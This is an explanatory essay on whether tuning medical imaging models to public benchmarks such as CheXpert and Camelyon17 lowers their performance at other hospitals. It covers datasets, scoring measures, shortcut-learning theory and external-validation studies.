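# Does optimising medical imaging models for benchmarks disfavour those that generalise across hospitals?

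## The claim, the datasets and the measures

Medical imaging models are programs, now mostly neural networks, that take an X-ray, a scan or a digitised tissue slide and estimate which findings it shows. Developers usually train them on a large public collection of images and compare them on a benchmark, which is a fixed public dataset with a fixed scoring method. This practice may mislead developers, because the model with the highest score may owe part of it to peculiarities of the hospital that supplied the images. Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) suggested this in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* after training ChexReason, a chest X-ray model whose score rose on one public dataset and fell on another.

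A hospital that buys such a model is almost never the one behind the benchmark. Its scanners and patients are different, and its radiologists word their reports differently. In *How to Train Your CheXDragon*, Van Uden, Irvin and colleagues (2023) write that models often perform worse in a new clinical setting, which limits how widely they can be adopted. A benchmark can mislead a buyer in several ways, and each calls for a different response. The advertised score may be too high for the buyer's hospital, in which case the buyer would discount it. The top-ranked product may not be the best one there, in which case the buyer would ignore the ranking. The vendor's latest round of tuning may also have made the product worse there than last year's version, in which case the buyer would ask for the old version back.

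### Five public datasets

Much of the evidence comes from a handful of collections, four of them of chest X-rays. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides 224,316 chest radiographs from 65,240 patients of Stanford Hospital, covering October 2002 to July 2017. Nearly all of these images were labelled by a rule-based program that searches the summary of each radiologist's report and marks 14 observations as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves them blank. Twelve are pathologies; the other two are "Support Devices" (tubes, pacemakers and the like) and "No Finding". The test set holds 500 studies, each a single examination with one or more images, and its labels are instead the majority vote of five radiologists who looked at the images.

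The second collection comes from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) began with eight diseases mined from radiology reports, and the team soon widened the list to 14. The resulting dataset, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 frontal films from 30,805 patients, and 60,412 of the films show none of the 14 findings. The patients are an unusual group because many had advanced lung disease, according to the release announcement (NIH, 2017). Seven of the 14 labels share their names with labels in CheXpert. The other seven include infiltration, nodule and hernia.

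*MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images from 65,379 patients who came through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. The labels come from a companion release, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), for which two tools extracted findings from the reports, both using CheXpert's list of search phrases. The categories therefore match CheXpert's and not those of the NIH set. This means a model trained on the Boston images can be tested on Stanford's with the same list of findings, whereas testing it on the NIH images from Bethesda changes both the hospital and the list.

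*PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) adds another country and language. It contains more than 160,000 images from 67,000 patients of San Juan Hospital in Alicante, Spain, gathered from 2009 to 2017, and its labels cover 174 findings. Physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand. A neural network then learned from these labels and labelled the rest.

Camelyon17, described by Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, contains 1,000 digitised slides of lymph nodes from five Dutch medical centres, which used scanners of three makes. The task is to find breast cancer that has spread to the node. A pathologist inspected every slide-level label, using a second stain to settle unclear cases.

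The original Camelyon17 competition did not test generalisation to new hospitals, because each of its five centres contributed 100 slides for training and 100 for testing, so the training data already covered every centre's stain and scanner. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a set of ten benchmarks built around changes of data source, cut the slides into small patches and kept one hospital out of training for use as a test. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives the counts for this version: 302,436 training patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, 33,560 test patches from the same hospitals, and 85,054 test patches from ten slides at a different one. The same-hospital test patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so scores on them are higher than they would be on new patients at those hospitals. *WILDS* also includes only datasets on which performance dropped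 substantially between sources, so it can help to explain such drops but not to estimate how common they are.

### Inside and outside the training data

In-distribution (ID) test data come from the same source as the training data. For example, a test is ID if the model was trained on some Stanford patients and tested on others. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source, which may mean a different hospital, scanner or labelling scheme (the list of findings, their definitions, and the procedure that turns reports or images into labels). For the Stanford model, films from Alicante are OOD in all three ways.

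The differences can be mundane. Bustos and colleagues point out that the heart looks larger when the X-ray beam passes from front to back, as it does in bedside films of patients who cannot stand, than when it passes from back to front. A model trained on few bedside films may therefore classify a normal heart as enlarged.

External validation, which is narrower than OOD testing, means testing a finished model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. Van Uden and colleagues tested models trained on CheXpert on data from Utah and from Dunedin, New Zealand, but first trained them further on labelled films from each place. This shows what a hospital could gain by adapting a model, but it isn't external validation for a hospital that plans to install a product unchanged. External validation would mean running the CheXpert-trained models on, for example, the Dunedin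 films without further training.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Reviewers checking MIMIC-CXR images for leftover personal details found a possible shortcut: text in the image naming a ward, such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit). If most films with this mark show fluid in the lungs, because patients in intensive care are sicker, a model could raise its score on the Boston data by recognising the mark. It would lose that gain at any hospital that does not print the mark. Bustos and colleagues give the same warning about tubes and catheters.

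### What the scores measure

Most chest X-ray models output a number between 0 and 1 for each finding. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. For example, suppose a model scores two films with fluid around the lung 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a film with fluid and a film without. The model orders three of these pairs correctly and one incorrectly (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all four would leave it at 0.75, but a hospital that flags films scoring above 0.5 would no longer flag any of them.

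Precision and recall describe the alarms. Suppose 10 films in 100 show a collapsed lung, and a model flags 12 films, 8 of them rightly. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 8/12 or 0.67. Recall is the share of true cases that the model flags, 8/10 or 0.80. (Clinicians call them positive predictive value and sensitivity.) The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

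F1 changes with the frequency of the disease, which matters a great deal when comparing hospitals. Suppose the same model is used at a hospital where only 10 films in 1,000 show a collapsed lung. If it still detects 8 of the 10 and still raises false alarms on 4 of every 90 healthy films, it will raise 44 false alarms. Precision falls to 0.15 and F1 to 0.26, although the model's detection and false-alarm rates are the same as at the first hospital and its AUROC may be too.

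Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all findings with equal weight. A model with an F1 of 0.80 on pleural effusion and 0.20 on fractures has a macro-F1 of 0.50 across the two, regardless of how many cases of each there are. In CheXpert's training data, 56% of studies show a support device and about 4% show a fracture, but both findings count equally in macro-F1. The score also depends on which findings are included, so a macro-F1 over 14 findings is not directly comparable with one over a shorter list.

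### How a leaderboard becomes a selection rule

Litjens and colleagues recall that researchers used to present results on their own, often proprietary, data and with measures of their own choosing, so readers could not compare two algorithms fairly. Public benchmarks solved this problem by scoring every algorithm on the same test set with the same measure. The scores also produce a ranking, which people use to choose between algorithms.

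Stanford ML Group's *What is CheXpert?* still displays the leaderboard of its closed competition, which ranks more than 200 entries by a single AUROC figure. *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019), the paper behind the second-place entry, states that the evaluation covers five of the 14 observations. The first seven entries all score 0.929 or 0.930, a difference too small to mean much. On the 200-study validation set, Irvin and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.858 for one model on atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), with an interval from 0.806 to 0.910. An average over five observations and 500 studies is more precise than that, but hardly to a thousandth. The leaderboard also shows how many of three radiologists each model outperformed, averaged over the observations. The winner scored 2.8 on this measure, while several entries below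 tenth place scored the maximum of 3.0. A different choice of measure would therefore have changed the winner even on the same Stanford films.

Selection by score began before the leaderboard. For their baseline, Irvin and colleagues tried four network designs and kept the one with the best results. During each training run they saved a copy of the model every 4,800 steps and kept the ten copies with the highest average AUROC on the five competition findings. They also compared five ways of treating uncertain labels and, for each finding, chose the one that scored best on the validation set. The leaderboard then compared the teams. Each of these steps favoured the higher score on images from Stanford, so nobody could tell from them whether a discarded model would have done better in Alicante.

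Pathology researchers also favour certain datasets. *Computational methods for metastasis detection in lymph nodes*, a systematic review of 73 studies, found that 26 used Camelyon16, the two-centre forerunner of Camelyon17, and eight used Camelyon17.

### Three claims

The scores in this table are invented. They keep apart three claims that people often run together.

| Model | Benchmark score | Outside score | Difference |
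|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

All three models score lower at outside hospitals than on their benchmark. The mildest of the claims is that this gap exists. Model B has a larger gap than model A but scores higher in both settings, so the gap can widen while models improve in both.

C is best on the benchmark but B is best outside the benchmark, which is a ranking failure. A hospital that buys C because it tops the leaderboard gets a result 0.02 worse than with B, but still better than with A, so the benchmark order still has some value.

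Whether there is also a trade-off depends on how C was made, which the table doesn't show. If C is B after further training, that training raised the benchmark score by 0.05 and lowered the score at other hospitals by 0.02, so the developer would have served those hospitals better by stopping earlier. If another team built C from scratch on other data, the scores alone don't explain why C does worse than B at other hospitals.

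The claims need different evidence. Showing a gap requires only one finished model and two test sets, provided that the labels mean the same thing in both and the score does not simply follow disease frequency, as F1 does. Showing a ranking failure requires many models, all scored on both test sets, which must be large enough to distinguish a difference of 0.02 from chance. When seven entries score within 0.001 of each other, their order will almost certainly change somewhat on other data, so a change of winner is weak evidence. Better evidence is how much a buyer loses by trusting the ranking, and whether the same models fall in the ranking at a second and third hospital.

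To show a trade-off, an experiment has to start from one model, make one change that raises the benchmark score, and measure the outside score before and after, preferably over several runs, since two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance. Comparing finished models is weaker evidence because they differ in architecture, data and tuning all at once. The gap between a single model's benchmark and outside scores is weaker still. To tell whether optimisation contributed to C's fall from 0.90 to 0.76, we would need its outside score before its last round of training. If that was 0.78, the training did harm, but if it was 0.70, the training helped at the outside hospital too, despite the gap of 0.14.

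## Theory: when a higher score at one hospital lowers the score at another

Learning a shortcut raises a model's score at the hospital that supplied its training images, but lowers its score at another hospital only under certain conditions. These conditions are easiest to see in a small invented example.

### A hospital marker

Suppose half of all films show a disease, and each film contains four cues. Three are signs of the disease whose accuracy is the same at every hospital. Two of these are clear and each right 80% of the time, while the third is fainter and right 65% of the time. The fourth cue is a marker, such as a ward name printed in the corner, that is right 85% of the time at hospital A. Each cue is equally accurate on diseased and healthy films, and within each group the cues err independently.

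The two clear signs are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of films and both wrong on 4%. They disagree on the remaining 32%. When they agree, the best rule at A follows them, even against the other two cues. (Each clear sign makes its answer four times as likely, so two make it 16 times as likely, while the marker and the faint sign together can push the other way by a factor of only about 10.5.) When they disagree they cancel out, and the best rule at A follows the marker. Its accuracy there is

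0.64 + 0.32 × 0.85 = 0.912

A model that ignores the marker has to break these ties with the faint sign, which gives

0.64 + 0.32 × 0.65 = 0.848

It scores 84.8% at every hospital because its cues don't change between hospitals. Learning the marker therefore raises the score by 6.4 percentage points on a benchmark made from A's films.

At hospital B the marker might be right only half the time, as it would be if B printed the same text on every film. The model that uses it then does no better than a coin on the ties and scores 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 80.0%. The same change that added 6.4 points at A has cost 4.8 points at B. Other values of the marker's accuracy at B give other results:

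| Marker's accuracy at B | Score at B with the marker | Compared with ignoring it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 91.2% | +6.4 | No gap, no trade-off |
| 75% | 88.0% | +3.2 | Gap only |
| 65% | 84.8% | 0 | Gap only |
| 50% | 80.0% | −4.8 | Gap and trade-off |
| 15% | 68.8% | −16.0 | Gap and trade-off |

If the marker is less accurate at B than at A, there is a gap between the model's scores at the two hospitals. There is a trade-off only if the marker's accuracy at B falls below 65%, the accuracy of the faint sign it displaces, because using the marker then lowers the score at B. If the marker is right 75% of the time at B, the model scores 3.2 points below its advertised score there, but still higher than a model that doesn't use the marker.

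The marker lowers the score at B because the model uses it in place of the faint sign. Without the faint sign, a model that ignored the marker would have to guess whenever the clear signs disagreed, and it would score 80.0% at every hospital. Using a marker that is right half the time at B would then do no harm there. The size of the effect also depends on how often the clear signs disagree. If each were right 99% of the time, they would disagree on about 2% of films, and the marker would raise the score by only 0.4 points at A and lower it by 0.3 at B.

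Whether training moves a model from the better rule to the worse one depends on the order in which it learns them. If a model learns the disease signs first and the marker last, its score at B rises to 84.8% and then drops to 80.0%, so the developer should have stopped earlier. If it learns the marker first, it starts at 85% at A and 50% at B, then rises to 91.2% at A and 80.0% at B as it learns the clear signs. Further training has then helped at both hospitals, although the finished model is still 4.8 points worse at B than one without the marker. There is some reason to expect this second order. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for a toy problem, that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, prioritises a shortcut. A score at B that keeps rising during training therefore doesn't prove that the model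 has avoided shortcuts.

### A theorem for linear models

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove a similar result for linear regression. They divide the features into two groups:

y = γ · x_inv + ε_inv

x_spu = y + α × ε_spu

Here y is the quantity to predict, such as the severity of a disease. The invariant features, x_inv, have the same relationship to y everywhere, apart from random noise ε_inv. Each spurious feature, x_spu, is a noisy copy of y. The factor α sets the amount of this noise and differs between the two data sources. A developer fits the coefficients on ID data and then has to use the same ones on OOD data.

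Their Theorem 1 concerns a developer who adds one more spurious feature to such a model. The squared error falls ID and rises OOD, provided that two conditions hold. One is a technicality: it rules out features whose coefficient would always be zero, which the developer could simply drop. The other does the real work. The new feature's α² must differ between the two sources by more than a threshold, which the appendix gives and which depends on the other features in the model. (The equations displayed with the theorem subtract the errors in the wrong order and refit the model on the OOD data. The proof makes the intended comparison clear, with ID coefficients used on both sources.)

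With one invariant and one spurious feature, it is possible to work out the threshold by hand. Let V be the variance of ε_inv, which is the error left over when the model uses only the invariant feature. Let N_A and N_B be the variance of the spurious feature's noise at hospitals A and B. Adding the spurious feature raises the error at B only if

N_B > 2 × N_A + V

If V = 1 and N_A = 1, adding the feature halves the error at A, from 1 to 0.5. If N_B is 2, the feature is twice as noisy at B, but adding it still lowers the error there from 1 to 0.75. There is a gap between the hospitals but no trade-off, because the feature reduces the error at both. If N_B is 5, the error at B rises from 1 to 1.5. As with the marker, the feature has to be much noisier at B than at A before using it does harm. If it is less noisy at B than at A, using it helps at both.

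The theorem shows that a trade-off can arise even in a very simple model. It doesn't show that the required change in α is typical of hospitals. In the version published in 2023, Teney and colleagues call the theoretical possibility "quite obvious" and base their argument on measurements instead, mainly on the lymph-node slides of Camelyon17.

### Five patterns and two explanations

Researchers usually study the question by plotting the OOD accuracy of many models against their ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues describe five patterns that the points can form. Four come from a large comparison by Florian Wenzel and colleagues, which reported no falling lines. Teney and colleagues added the fifth, a falling line, in which models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy.

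| Pattern of the dots | Explanation | Result of picking the highest ID score |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift | A model that is also good OOD |
| Vertical line | Underspecification | OOD performance left to chance |
| No clear trend | Underspecification, with more varied ID scores | OOD performance largely left to chance |
| Falling line | Misspecification | A model that is poor OOD |
| Low horizontal line | Severe shift | A poor model OOD, like all the others |

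*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term underspecified for a training procedure that can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Such models may still behave very differently elsewhere. Suppose the marker in the example were right only 65% of the time at A, like the faint sign. A model could then break ties with either cue and score 84.8% at A, the best possible score there. At B, where the marker is right half the time, the model that uses the marker would score 80.0% and the one that uses the faint sign would score 84.8%. A developer looking only at A's films has no reason to prefer either model, and which one training produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed (the number that sets a model's starting weights and the order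 of its training images).

The original version of the example, in which the marker is right 85% of the time at A, is a case of misspecification. Using the marker raises a model's score at A, so the best model for A is not the best model for B. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and mention a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors who drew the ink may have known things that the photograph doesn't show. A model therefore needs the ink to get the best possible score on such photographs, but the ink may be missing when the model is used to help make the diagnosis.

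The two explanations call for different remedies. In the underspecified case, a developer can test both models at B and choose the better one without giving up anything at A. In the misspecified case, the developer must give up 6.4 points at A to gain 4.8 at B, and will rank lower on a leaderboard that uses A's films. Underspecification can easily produce a ranking failure, since chance then decides which of several near-equal models comes first. It does not produce a trade-off, because raising the ID score isn't what lowers the score at B.

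Retraining helps to distinguish structural conflict from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if structural conflict were the only problem, two models trained in the same way should have the same defects. If models that differ only in their random seed score the same on in-distribution data but differently on out-of-distribution data, the training procedure is underspecified. The two problems can occur together.

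Teney and colleagues also order the patterns by the size of the shift, from a rising line for mild shifts, through underspecification and misspecification, to a low horizontal line for the most severe. They describe this ordering as "rather informal", and it needs qualifying because the shift that matters is the one in the features a model uses. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that rules depending on few features carry over to a new distribution if the two distributions overlap enough on the features that truly matter and on those the rule relies on. The distributions can differ in any way on the rest. Hospital B could use another scanner and print its logo on every film without harming a rule that depends on neither. The guarantee doesn't cover a rule that relies on the marker unless A's films already include enough of the combinations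 of marker and disease signs that occur at B. Preferring rules with few features doesn't by itself avoid shortcuts, because the best single-cue rule at A is to follow the marker.

### Why the two scores often rise together

Older theory uses a measure of the distance between two data sources to limit how much a model's accuracy can differ between them. In the example this distance is 0.35, because A and B differ only in whether the marker is right 85% or 50% of the time. No model's accuracy can therefore differ by more than 35 points between A and B. The actual difference of 11.2 points is within this limit, but the limit doesn't determine which model is more accurate at B.

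Measurements on everyday photographs were far more regular than this. *Accuracy on the Line* compared more than 3,000 trained models across several pairs of data sources. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, a straight line accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set. Models stayed on the line when their size, length of training or amount of training data changed. In this pattern, called accuracy on the line, models lose accuracy on the new data, but a model with a higher ID score also has a higher OOD score.

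The line is straight only after a probit transformation, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors.

*Accuracy on the Line* also offers a simple model that produces such a line. Diseased and healthy cases form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. At the new hospital, the distance between the clouds is multiplied by a, their spread is multiplied by c, and their centres also move some distance in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with high probability,

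probit(OOD accuracy) ≈ (a / c) × probit(ID accuracy)

The error in this approximation shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The paper's simulation uses a = 0.7 and c = 1. With these values, a model with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy gets about 75.8% out of distribution, and one with 97.7% gets about 91.9%, so both lose accuracy but their ranking stays the same.

This result doesn't show whether a higher score at one hospital can lower the score at another, because its assumptions rule that out. Both a and c are positive, so the line has to rise. The factor a also weakens all the evidence in the same proportion, whereas at hospital B the marker fails and the disease signs work as well as before. The shift is also in a random direction, which in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to any given classifier, so it rarely affects the cue that a model relies on. When a model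 relies on a shortcut, the change between hospitals does affect that cue. According to the paper, the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction. Replacing the marker with uninformative text has much the same effect on a model that has learned to follow the marker.

The simple model also predicts that the line will weaken if the new source changes the pattern of random variation between pixels, and the results of an experiment matched this prediction. The line explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy when the researchers added independent noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, but 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. Camelyon17 was another exception to the linear trend.

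### Wrong labels that a model memorises

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors in the training labels can reverse the slope of the line. The explanation requires wrong labels, a model that memorises them, and many nuisance features, which are features irrelevant to the task. It does not require a single strong shortcut like the marker.

Suppose some healthy films are labelled "diseased". The true signs of disease can't explain these labels, so a model that trains until it makes no errors on its training data has to fit them using whatever else distinguishes those films, such as small differences in contrast or positioning. It ends up giving a little weight to many irrelevant details. These weights barely reduce its accuracy on new films from the same hospital. At another hospital, many of the details may change at once, and their small effects can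 add up.

Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier under three conditions. The weights on the k nuisance features in use must lie between a minimum τ and a maximum M. The shift must push against these weights, by an average amount g per feature. Finally, the classifier's margins on the films it calls diseased, meaning the distance of its score from the decision boundary, must be no larger than τ × g × k. If C is the largest such margin and σ measures how much the shift varies, the probability that the shift flips the classification of such a film is at least

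1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k × (τg − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

For example, if every nuisance feature has a weight of 0.1 and the new hospital shifts each one by an average of 0.5 in the harmful direction, each feature lowers the score by 0.05 on average. Ten such features lower it by 0.5 in total, so a film with a margin of 1 will usually still be classified correctly. A hundred lower it by 5, and with C = 1 and σ = 1, the formula implies that the model will be wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

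More data can therefore lower OOD accuracy. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise, and the model puts weight on more nuisance features. In simulations with one true signal and 299 nuisance features, ID accuracy rose with dataset size, while OOD accuracy fell if there was label noise and rose if there wasn't.

The researchers then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images, to which they had added wrong labels and an artificial link between region and label. Among networks that had fitted every training label, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. Without the wrong labels, networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, even though the artificial link remained. The relationship was also positive, but weaker, among networks that had not memorised all the wrong labels, for instance because training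 stopped early.

This limits how far the result applies to chest X-rays. Programs that search radiology reports certainly produce some wrong labels, but the experiment added label noise with a probability of 0.5, which is extreme. Developers of X-ray models also rarely train until the model makes no errors on its training images. Irvin and colleagues, for example, kept the saved copies that scored best on validation images. The mechanism is more plausible for a model trained very long on noisy labels than for a typical leaderboard entry.

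The amount of doubt left by the true evidence probably explains why the satellite result also seems to contradict the marker example, where a shortcut causes a trade-off without any label noise. In the marker example, the disease signs leave 32% of films undecided, so using the marker can increase accuracy at A substantially. If the true evidence is enough to decide nearly every case, a shortcut can increase accuracy only slightly.

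### Outside tests that cannot reveal a trade-off

Even if trade-offs are possible, many plots could show rising lines because harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) suggest another explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, which is that the shortcuts may still work on the outside test sets. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they checked still show the line.

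In the marker example, suppose a developer also tests both models at hospital C, where the marker is right 75% of the time. The model that uses the marker scores 88.0% there and the other scores 84.8%, so the model with the marker does better at C, as it did at A. The developer might conclude that it has learned nothing harmful and sell it to hospital B, where it does worse than the other model. The test at C was an external validation and its result was correct for C, but it couldn't reveal the trade-off because the marker was still better there than the evidence it displaced.

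Salaudeen and colleagues call such test sets misspecified, meaning unsuitable for detecting reliance on shortcuts. Teney and colleagues use the word differently. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of Salaudeen and colleagues' work from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, advises researchers to prefer benchmarks that do not show accuracy on the line. It gives the example of a model that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it, and so would miss patients who have not yet been given one.

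Studies commonly find that specialised methods for handling new data sources struggle to beat ordinary training on pooled data. *Domain Generalization*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, argues that this finding comes mainly from datasets where the mix of images changes but the same image would still get the same label. In the marker example, the relationship between image and label changes, because an identical film, including the ward name, is more likely to show disease at A than at B. Success on datasets where that relationship stays the same is weak evidence of success where it changes.

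These arguments show that a model can rely on shortcuts even when OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, but they don't show that harmful shifts are common. If researchers keep only the test sets where this relationship fails, a hospital would learn little about how likely it is to see such a failure. A stress test should include the worst plausible shift, but estimating how often trade-offs occur requires a representative sample of hospitals, including those where the relationship holds. Even then, an average can mislead. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports subsets of standard test sets where higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy, although the two rise together overall.

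### What theory can settle

These results prove that optimising a model for one hospital can lower its score at another, but doesn't always. In each result, the outcome depends on an assumption about the shift between hospitals: how far α changes, whether the clouds move in a random direction, or whether the nuisance features all push the wrong way. The values for real hospitals can't be derived mathematically, and Teney and colleagues write that the frequency of inverse patterns is "difficult to estimate". A single shortcut lowers the score at hospital B if it is less accurate than the evidence it displaces on the B films where the two disagree. Hospital A's films can't be used to check this, because they don't show how accurate the marker is at B.

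## Tests at outside hospitals: how far scores fall and why

External validation shows how much a model's score changes at an outside hospital, but most research teams skip it. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 studies of neural networks in radiology from 2015 to 2019. Only 169 (31%) tested the network on outside data, and 60 of those used a public dataset.

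### How far scores fall

Kelly and colleagues could compare inside and outside scores directly in 77 studies, and the outside score was 6% lower on average. Results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and in 60 of the 77 studies (78%) the loss was 10% or less. The average mixes several measures, including AUROC, accuracy and the overlap between outlines drawn by a model and by an expert, so it is only a rough guide. A 6% fall would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.85. Because guessing scores 0.50, the model would lose more than an eighth of its advantage over guessing.

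*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) examined 86 algorithms, all used for diagnosis. On outside data, 70 (81%) scored lower, 42 (49%) lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 21 (24%) lost at least 0.10. The journalist Erik Ridley reports in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* that just under 5% gained 0.05 or more.

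None of the study characteristics that Yu and colleagues examined was associated with the size of the fall, so it is hard for a hospital to know how much to subtract from an algorithm's advertised score. If it subtracted 0.05 from every score, the result would be too low for about half of these algorithms and at least 0.05 too high for a quarter of them.

Newer models may do better, but the evidence is thin. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for studies from January 2022 to June 2025 and found only six eligible ones, all of CT or MRI scans. Only four of the six gave an AUROC for both internal and outside tests, and the median fall was about 0.03. Specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears, sometimes fell much further. One model still detected 86% of neck fractures in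 an older group of outside patients, but its specificity dropped from 94% to 70%, which raised false alarms from 6 to 30 per 100 healthy patients.

### A large fall and several small ones

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, report one of the larger recent falls in scores. They took three networks trained on mammograms from Duke University to estimate whether a breast mass is cancerous, and tested them on mammograms from Emory University. The networks were VGG-16, an ordinary image network; ProtoPNet, which compares each new image with typical examples from its training data; and IAIA-BL, a version of ProtoPNet penalised during training for using anything outside the mass.

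| Network | AUROC at Duke | AUROC at Emory | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| VGG-16 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The average fall is 0.12, but this estimate is imprecise. The test sets had only 78 images at Duke and 103 at Emory, and each network's 95% confidence intervals at the two sites overlap.

The AUROC figures also understate the practical problem. Moffett and colleagues set each network's threshold on the Duke images and kept it at Emory. IAIA-BL flagged 18 of 42 benign images at Duke (43%) and 65 of 76 at Emory (86%), so a hospital that installed it unchanged would have received false alarms for most benign masses.

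A shortcut in the background of the image probably doesn't explain IAIA-BL's fall, because 94% of its strongest responses at Duke and almost 100% at Emory lay inside the region marked by radiologists. (Emory's radiologists drew looser boxes, which would raise the Emory figure somewhat.) Emory's patients were younger, and all its images came from Hologic machines, whereas four-fifths of Duke's test images came from GE machines. The training set was also small, at 516 images, so it may not have included some of the ways masses appear at Emory.

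Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues report much smaller losses in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (2026). They trained five network designs on 153,255 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, and tested them for seven findings on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. At 512 × 512 pixels, AUROC fell by 0.9 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale.

Each of these losses is the gap between the Boston-trained network's score and that of a network of the same design trained on the outside hospital's own films, with both tested on the same films. It is not a fall from the network's score in Boston. The best design started from DINOv3, a network that Meta had pretrained on everyday images. After training in Boston, it scored 78.3 on the NIH films and 80.7 on the Stanford films. The locally trained versions scored 79.3 and 83.3, so the Boston version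 lost 1.0 point at the NIH and 2.6 at Stanford. By this measure it transferred better to the NIH, although its score there was lower. The NIH scores are lower because the test is harder or its labels are less reliable.

This comparison is useful to a hospital deciding whether to build its own model, but it probably understates the harm from changing hospitals. The Boston networks had about twice as many training films as the NIH ones, and the extra data may have made up for some of the loss. The five designs ranked in the same order on both test sets, whether they had trained in Boston or locally. At least in this small group, a developer who picked the best design at one hospital would also have picked the best one for the others.

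### Explanations that need no shortcut

Hospitals differ in how difficult their cases are. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.95 for severe cases of a disease and 0.75 for mild ones at every hospital. Its overall AUROC would be 0.91 at a hospital where 80% of the cases are severe, and 0.81 at one where only 30% are. That drop of 0.10 would put the model in the worst quarter of the algorithms in the review by Yu and colleagues, even though it performs equally well at both hospitals on patients with the same severity of disease.

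Case mix can also raise an outside score. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, mentions an outside test on a public breast ultrasound set that contained very straightforward examples. The review *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes a model for this eye cancer whose AUROC rose from 0.864 in internal testing to 0.931 at the Mayo Clinic, possibly because lesions turned into cancer at a different rate there. Yu and colleagues advise caution about such gains, which may come from unrepresentative data or from test data that leaked into training.

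Accuracy, like F1, is affected by prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, and it is among the measures that Kelly and colleagues averaged. Differences in prevalence between hospitals can also badly distort AUROC when a test set mixes films from several of them, as the pneumonia study below shows.

Selective publication could bias the reviews in either direction. Kelly and colleagues suspect selective publication because so many published models did well on both internal and external tests. A team whose model does much worse at a second hospital may decide not to publish, in which case the true gap is larger than the reviews suggest. But journals and researchers also favour high scores, and an unusually high score is partly luck, especially in small studies (the median study in that review had 460 patients). That luck doesn't carry over to a second test, so the score would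 tend to fall even on new patients at the same hospital. Part of the published gap may therefore not come from changing hospitals.

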